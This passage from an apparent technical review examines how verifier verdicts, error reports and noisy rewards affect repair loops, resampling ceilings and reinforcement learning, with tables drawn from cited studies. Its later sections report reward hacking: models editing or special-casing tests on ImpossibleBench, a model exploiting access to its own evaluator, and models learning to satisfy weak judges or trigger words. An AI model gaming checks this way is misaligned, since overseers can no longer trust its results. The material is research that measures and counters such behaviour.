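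Given the error rates and pass rate inferred in the previous section, this evaluator's verdicts supply 0.162 bits of information. Reversing a random 25% of them reduces this to about 0.035 bits, a loss of nearly 80%. If this information were the limit on DIANOIA's accuracy, the loss should have had a visible effect.

The explanation may be that the later stages don't need the evaluator's verdicts. The reviewers and the synthesiser can read the problem and the proposed solutions, which together determine the correct answer. They can redo the arithmetic, so the verdicts don't limit what they can know. The verdicts would limit only a system that chose by them alone. Flipping 50% of the evidence at random would leave zero bits of information in it, and would show whether the evaluator contributes anything.

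This is all consistent with Theorem 3.5(a), which concerns how much a report reveals about quality. But it weakens the inference from that theorem to the claim that information about quality determines how much a system can improve.

### Experiments that vary the detail

If a bare verdict is not enough for repair, more detailed feedback should produce better repairs. Stechly and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in 2024, so as a measure of what models can do, their results are mainly of historical interest. In different versions of the test, a checker that made no mistakes told GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong, also described the first error, or listed all the errors. For comparison, they repeated the original prompt, without feedback or earlier answers, until the checker accepted an answer.

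| Task (100 problems each) | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues found very little difference between the three kinds of feedback and concluded that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. This conclusion fits three of the tasks but not Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty step raised accuracy by 27 points. Listing the remaining errors didn't help further, perhaps because the first mistake often causes later steps in a plan to fail.

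Whether an error report is sufficient for repair depends on the model that receives it. Mystery Blocksworld differs from Blocksworld only in its names, so a report of the first faulty step contains equivalent information, but GPT-4 couldn't use it.

A later experiment used a stronger model and much harder problems. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collected 121 competition problems that involve constructing a mathematical object with certain properties. One problem is to find a 10 × 10 matrix of rank at most 3, with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. Such a matrix is hard to find, but a program can easily check it.

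OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60.54% of the problems when it received feedback only on the format of its answers. When the checker also described mathematical errors, for example that the rank was too high, the score rose to 66.94%, which removed about 16% of the failures. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the detail from that of the verdict, so some of the gain might have come from learning that an answer was wrong and trying again. GPT-5 later scored 82.0% on the benchmark in the main evaluation, a far bigger improvement than o3-mini got from the added feedback.

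More recent work suggests that feedback can improve new proposals without helping to repair old ones. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, searched for numerical methods that solve differential equations while preserving properties such as conservation of energy. A language model proposed the structure of a method, a conventional program calculated the coefficients, and a separate verifier checked the result. The verifier's standards were the same throughout, but the model received different records of earlier proposals:

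| Source of proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Model with full measurements of earlier proposals | 55.0% |
| Model with a record organised to show varied designs | 53.3% |
| Model with only the structure of earlier proposals | 26.7% |
| Model with no record | 16.7% |
| Random search | 13.3% |

After a failed proposal, the model sometimes refined it and sometimes started afresh. The verifier accepted refined and fresh proposals at almost the same rate (20 of 42 and 25 of 55). Of 638 proposals that had no valid coefficients and whose conflicting equations could be identified, 637 violated the same compatibility condition. De Curtò and de Zarzà plausibly suggest that refining had no clear advantage because this condition concerns the whole design, so a small edit was unlikely to fix it.

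The model seems to have used measurements of past failures to propose better designs, which raises the pass rate of each new proposal and therefore coverage. The comparison is confounded, however, because the models and their assigned roles followed different schedules in each condition. The best single method came from the condition with only structural records, so the feedback that produces the largest number of acceptable solutions need not produce the best one.

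### Wrong reports do damage

A repair loop can do worse with an incorrect report than with no report. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) studied this with IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword. A judge model reported on a response, the original model revised it, and the program checked the requirements again.

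When the judge saw the response but not the instructions, revising from its reports lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. These revisions fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When the model was asked to revise without a report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge's reports hardly changed how many faults the model repaired, but they caused it to break far more requirements it had already met.

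Kumar and colleagues then compared different kinds of report on 300 responses, using a judge that could see the instructions. The comparison included a "certificate", in which the checking program listed exactly which requirements the response had failed.

| Report | Change in requirements met (percentage points) | Satisfied requirements wrongly reported as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | +7.4 | 1.2% |
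| Judge's comments in free text | +5.9 | 51.9% |
| No report, only a request to revise | +5.9 | not applicable |
| Judge's score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 | not applicable |
| Judge's list of failed requirement types | +1.3 | 60.5% |

The most precise report produced the largest gain and the least precise one the smallest. The gains didn't follow the variety of possible reports, since the certificate took fewer distinct values than the judge's lists or comments did. But variety is different from mutual information with quality, because a long report can take many values and still be mostly wrong, while the certificate shows almost exactly which requirements failed. The result is therefore evidence against predicting gains from the total number of bits in a report, but it is compatible with predicting them from the number of bits the report provides about the faults.

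It is also tentative. Kumar and colleagues had committed to a different prediction, and noticed the link with precision only after that prediction failed. They then predicted the link for two more benchmarks, where it held. Each of those tests ranked only three kinds of feedback, so the predicted order had a one in six chance of appearing by luck, and the perfect certificate was bound to do well.

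The same two benchmarks are a direct example of feedback that is sufficient for quality but not for repair. On GSM8K and on HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions, the certificate showed only that an answer was wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points on GSM8K and by about 4 on HaluEval. Reports from Claude Haiku 4.5, which could be mistaken but could also explain what was wrong, raised accuracy by 5.7 and 15.7 points, respectively. On HaluEval, the judge could also see source material about the question, so its reports may have passed on facts as well as criticism. That explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, but the difference between the two kinds of feedback there is small enough to be due to chance.

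This works only if the judge is good enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same material, raised HaluEval accuracy by only 1.3 points and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.0. Even a bare verdict is important for repair, because it identifies which answers to leave alone. When the model had to revise every GSM8K answer without a report, it spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions, whereas with the certificate none were spoiled.

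### Training when every attempt fails

Verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe a widely used method called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same problem and updates the model according to their relative rewards. In its simplest form, the update for attempt i depends on

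Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward in the group. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and every attempt fails, then every Aᵢ is zero. The model learns nothing from that problem, even though each verdict is correct.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight attempts in a group 92% of the time. Groups in which every attempt passes are equally useless for training. In both cases, the attempts don't differ in quality, so even a perfect verifier can't distinguish between them.

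More detailed execution feedback can restore some variation. Menet and colleagues define a reward as the share of tests that a program passes. If three attempts pass 0, 3 and 6 tests out of 10, a pass/fail reward treats them alike, while this reward gives Aᵢ values of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. These differences give no information about Q, because all three programs are wrong. They can still guide training, but only if passing more tests tends to bring a program closer to correct.

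Menet and colleagues distinguish such numerical rewards from written test reports, which include error messages and the point where the program stopped. Adding a written report to the prompt for the next attempt may make success possible where repeated sampling had failed. Advice from Wu and Raghunathan's trained evaluator similarly led to successes on science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt. If training includes such revised attempts, some groups will contain a success to reinforce.

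A model can also learn from execution records without any reward, as in the training of Meta's Code World Model. A failing program provides as many lines to predict as a correct one, and practice predicting them may help a model find its own errors later.

How much a model learns from verdicts also depends on the model. Mao and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo saved at different points in its training. Two of them each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

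Some later versions improved even when the rewards were random and so had zero mutual information with correctness. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy began at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The random rewards couldn't have taught the model which answers were right, so the improvement must have drawn on abilities it already had, which the instruction helped bring out.

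## When solutions are optimised to pass the verifier

The mutual information I(Q*; e) depends on the solutions as well as the verifier, so it can fall even if the tests stay the same. A test suite that reliably indicates whether a model's programs are correct can become unreliable after the model is trained on the results of those tests.

### Every possible solution, or nearly all solutions so far

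The strongest guarantee is that some decoder g satisfies Q* = g(e) for every solution a model could write. The report e then determines intended quality under any distribution of solutions, so the guarantee holds under any amount of optimisation. A weaker guarantee is that Q* = g(e) has held for nearly all the solutions seen so far. This concerns only one distribution and gives little information about solutions too rare to have been seen.

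Even if the model never changes, rare exceptions can make up a large share of the programs that pass. Suppose a suite wrongly passes one in every 1,000 programs the model writes and makes no other mistakes. On a task where 60% of the programs are correct, only 0.17% of the passing programs are wrong. On a task where one program in 1,000 is correct, half of the passing programs are wrong. Exceptions matter most on hard tasks because keeping only the passing programs divides each one's probability by the pass rate. Training can increase their share much further, because it can make the model nearly always write a program that it almost never wrote before.

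*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. One of these studies used an automated search to find known-incorrect patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The search found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. The strong guarantee is false for those tasks, even if the tests accurately judge the patches that models usually write.

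### The 88% ceiling

The incomplete suite from earlier passes every correct solution and 20% of the wrong ones. If 60% of all solutions are correct, 88.2% of passing solutions are correct. A user who draws solutions until one passes gets a random passing solution, so it has an 88.2% chance of being correct however many draws it takes.

With at most K draws, the chance of ending up with a correct solution is

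0.882 × (1 − 0.32ᴷ)

because 32% of solutions fail. This gives 60.0% for one draw, 79.2% for two, 85.3% for three and 87.9% for five. The general limit, which restates the odds rule from Aksu as a probability, is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

If α is zero, the limit is 100% for any β below 1, because drawing more solutions can make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances.

The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model is right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% on the rest, which still averages 60%. With unlimited draws, 97.8% of accepted solutions to the easy tasks are correct, but only 68.2% of those to the hard tasks are, so the ceiling falls to 83.0%.

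Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on models that are now old. They drew at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, used the original tests as the verifier, and checked the passing solutions with much larger test suites. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. Even with unlimited draws, some models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, because it was higher than the share of their passing solutions that were correct.

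For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues describe HumanEval as 58% easy tasks, which the model solves 87% of the time, and 42% hard tasks, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong solutions. These values imply that a single attempt is correct 55.9% of the time and that resampling until a solution passes, with no limit on attempts, would raise this to 71.6%. On the hard tasks, only 37% of passing solutions would be correct. The model usually passes easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution is less likely to be correct. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free.

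These ceilings may be somewhat too low, because the larger suites also reject programs over edge cases that the task doesn't specify. In a later study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong.

A verifier that gives scores can also raise the limit on accuracy. Suppose it gives its top score to 30% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. If 60% of all solutions are correct, those with the top score are correct 97.8% of the time, and a user needs 5.4 draws on average to get a top-scoring solution. The limit then depends on how the verifier behaves at its strictest setting. According to theoretical work in the same survey, results from small numbers of draws can't predict this limit.

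### From 88% to zero bits

Resampling doesn't change the model. Suppose instead the model learns to make its wrong solutions pass the verifier, while 60% of its solutions are still correct.

| Share of wrong solutions that pass (α) | Pass rate | Share of passing solutions that are correct | I(Q*; e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 88.2% | 0.616 bits |
| 50% | 80% | 75.0% | 0.322 bits |
| 80% | 92% | 65.2% | 0.113 bits |
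| 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 0 bits |

In the last row, every solution gets the same report, so the report carries no information about Q*, and all 0.971 bits of uncertainty remain. The pass rate rises from 68% to 100%, so anyone who watched only the pass rate might conclude that the model had improved. Checking Theorem 3.5(a) wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the report still supplies all of H(Q_T), which has fallen from 0.904 bits to zero.

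A pass rate of 100% can also come from real improvement. Rajput and colleagues analyse a model that trains only on corrections to solutions the verifier rejected. Wrong solutions that the verifier accepted never enter the training data, so under the paper's assumptions the error rate settles near the share of solutions that were wrong but accepted at the start. In the example, this share is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, so the model would be correct 92% of the time and pass every test. This result comes from theory and simulation, but in their experiments with real language models, the training made the model worse.

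Both models pass the tests 100% of the time, although one is correct 92% of the time and the other 60%. The tests provide zero bits of information about Q* in either case, so telling the models apart requires other evidence about quality.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models satisfy tests at the expense of the task. They took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. They altered a single expected value in one version and added a check that conflicted with an existing one in the other. The instructions told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were faulty. A program that follows the description must fail these tests, so every pass comes from a wrong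 solution.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with conflicting checks. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value. Some passing solutions changed the tests, and others worked only for the cases tested.

The benchmark removes every legitimate way to pass, so these percentages measure what a model does in that situation. A model that can solve most of its tasks will face it less often, so the percentages are not estimates of α on ordinary tasks.

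Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with the description, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked models to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some passes under that prompt could reflect a different reading of the task. That can't explain all of them, because both models' pass rates stayed above 85% when the prompt no longer asked them to pass the tests.

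Repeated feedback increased the behaviour somewhat. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting versions. Letting a model hand a faulty task to a person reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting versions from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

### Training when the verifier's error rates stay fixed

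Training gives a model far more opportunity to adapt than a few submissions do. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what should happen if the verifier's error rates stay the same throughout. A correct solution earns the reward with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α. The difference between these is

J = 1 − α − β

In their simplest model, the share of wrong solutions, w, changes at the rate

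dw/dt = −η · (J / σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong solutions become rarer. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong solutions take over. The rate is also zero when w = 1, because a model that never writes a correct solution gives training nothing to reinforce.

J is zero exactly when a verdict carries no information. The two measures differ when J is negative. A user can then reverse the misleading verdicts, but the training algorithm uses the rewards as they are, so the model gets worse.

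Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with randomly reversed rewards. Their theoretical model predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning without lowering final accuracy, but real training stops after a limited time. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the rewards had no errors.

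### Training when the model can exploit the errors

In the worked example, J starts at 0.8, which predicts steady improvement, but falls to zero as the model learns to make its wrong solutions pass. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such drift by training two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors of their choice to the verifier and still measure true accuracy. With the exact verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

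When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, α rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every attempt earned the reward, so the models had little to learn from and progress stalled. This is the collapse to zero bits in a real training run, although the models' accuracy stayed well above its starting level.

The initial value of α predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial α but led to worse results, particularly for OLMo3-7B, perhaps because the rewards now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

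In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With one word, OLMo3-7B's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and with another it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact verifier. To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues took the outputs that contained a trigger and averaged their advantages, calculated from the exact verifier's rewards:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over outputs y that contain trigger t

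If C(t) is positive, outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average, and rewarding them usually leads to a plateau. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is common from the start, training reinforces a behaviour that conflicts with correct answers, and accuracy collapses. If C(t) is negative but the trigger is rare at first, it tends to disappear before it does much harm.

Systematic false rejections were less damaging. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so β started near 100%. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though later than it otherwise would have. A model can often avoid a false rejection by presenting a correct answer differently, but not if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

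Gupta and Joshi also describe a more realistic case, in which a small model trained on programming problems could modify the program that evaluated it. By the end of training, 99.9% of its attempts exploited this ability and 1.2% of its solutions were correct.

### Why noisy rewards often work anyway

Many models still improve with imperfect rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP. For each group of attempts at the same problem, they reversed all the test results with a fixed probability, the noise rate. Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890, measured with the unaltered tests. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of this at noise rates up to 20% and was about 2 points lower at 30%. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change in score at 20% noise runs from a 2.9-point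 loss to a 1.8-point gain.

Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage A. With noise rate q, the average advantage is therefore

(1 − q)A + q(−A) = (1 − 2q)A

At 20% noise, the training signal still points in the right direction, with 60% of its original strength. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so no type of wrong program earned the reward reliably. They state that the experiment doesn't model persistent blind spots in the verifier.

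They also trained with judge models instead of the tests, and a judge's errors can persist. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from training with the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the second is consistent with a model learning to satisfy its judge.

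Wrong answer keys are another kind of persistent error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training models after replacing some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the answers had little effect. Qwen tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems.

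Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the more extreme claims about how well this training tolerates wrong answers in its data. They checked a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as 100% wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. When trained on only the wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on a mathematics benchmark than when trained on correct ones, and no higher than when rewarded only for the format of its answers.

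Real mistakes by human annotators also reduced the accuracy of trained models. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost only 1.5 points on average with 10% wrong answers, similar to the losses Plesner and colleagues found at moderate noise. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, wrong answer keys gradually lower accuracy, and false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus and collapse. Their conclusion seems the best reading of the evidence, though 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey use a Qwen model.

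Training on an incomplete test suite doesn't always lead to exploitation. In one study in the survey, faulty MBPP tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't change accuracy on other problems, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 800 steps. A model learns to exploit a gap in the tests only if its incorrect programs already pass because of that gap often enough for training to reinforce them.

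So noisy rewards are good enough if J stays positive, the model sometimes finds correct solutions, and it can't learn to trigger false acceptances. The last condition is hard to check in advance. The best evidence comes from measuring α on the model's own solutions at several points during training, using a measure of quality other than the verifier.

### Hidden tests, renewed tests and proof checkers

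New tests can restore information that the old ones no longer provide. In the last row of the worked example, every solution passes the old suite. A fresh suite that passes all the correct solutions and catches 80% of the wrong ones would bring I(Q*; e) back to 0.616 bits. If the fresh suite had nearly the same gaps as the old one and caught only 10% of the wrong solutions, it would supply just 0.055 bits. New tests therefore have to cover the mistakes the model makes now, which may differ from those it made before training.

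Hidden tests also have to stay independent of the model. If developers repeatedly use the results to choose or train models, solutions become optimised to pass the hidden tests too. Hiding tests can also make legitimate tasks harder, because visible tests often contain requirements that the task description omits. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but performance on the original tasks fell too. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. Models could no longer edit the tests, but they could still write solutions to fit the particular cases tested.

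Repairing a test suite can be worthwhile if the repairs are sound. In the study of faulty MBPP tests, fixing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. But in another study from the survey, 61.9% of repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference patch.

Occasionally using an exact verifier can also help. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty verifier and the exact one. With the exact verifier used once every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps. In most cases the faulty verifier's α still rose to 100%, because the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. From then on the faulty verifier rewarded every attempt, so all the useful signal came from the exact one.

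Stroebl and colleagues point out that proof checkers avoid the resampling ceiling because a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof. With α = 0, the limit on accuracy is 100%, and neither resampling nor training can produce an invalid proof that passes. This holds only if the model can't alter the checker or add its own axioms. It also applies only to the formal statement, which may not match what the user meant.

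Such mismatches are common enough to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. If the model also writes the formal statement, optimisation can alter the translation instead of the proof. In one system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Even with a sound proof checker, resampling until an answer was accepted would therefore face a ceiling much like the 88% in the example.
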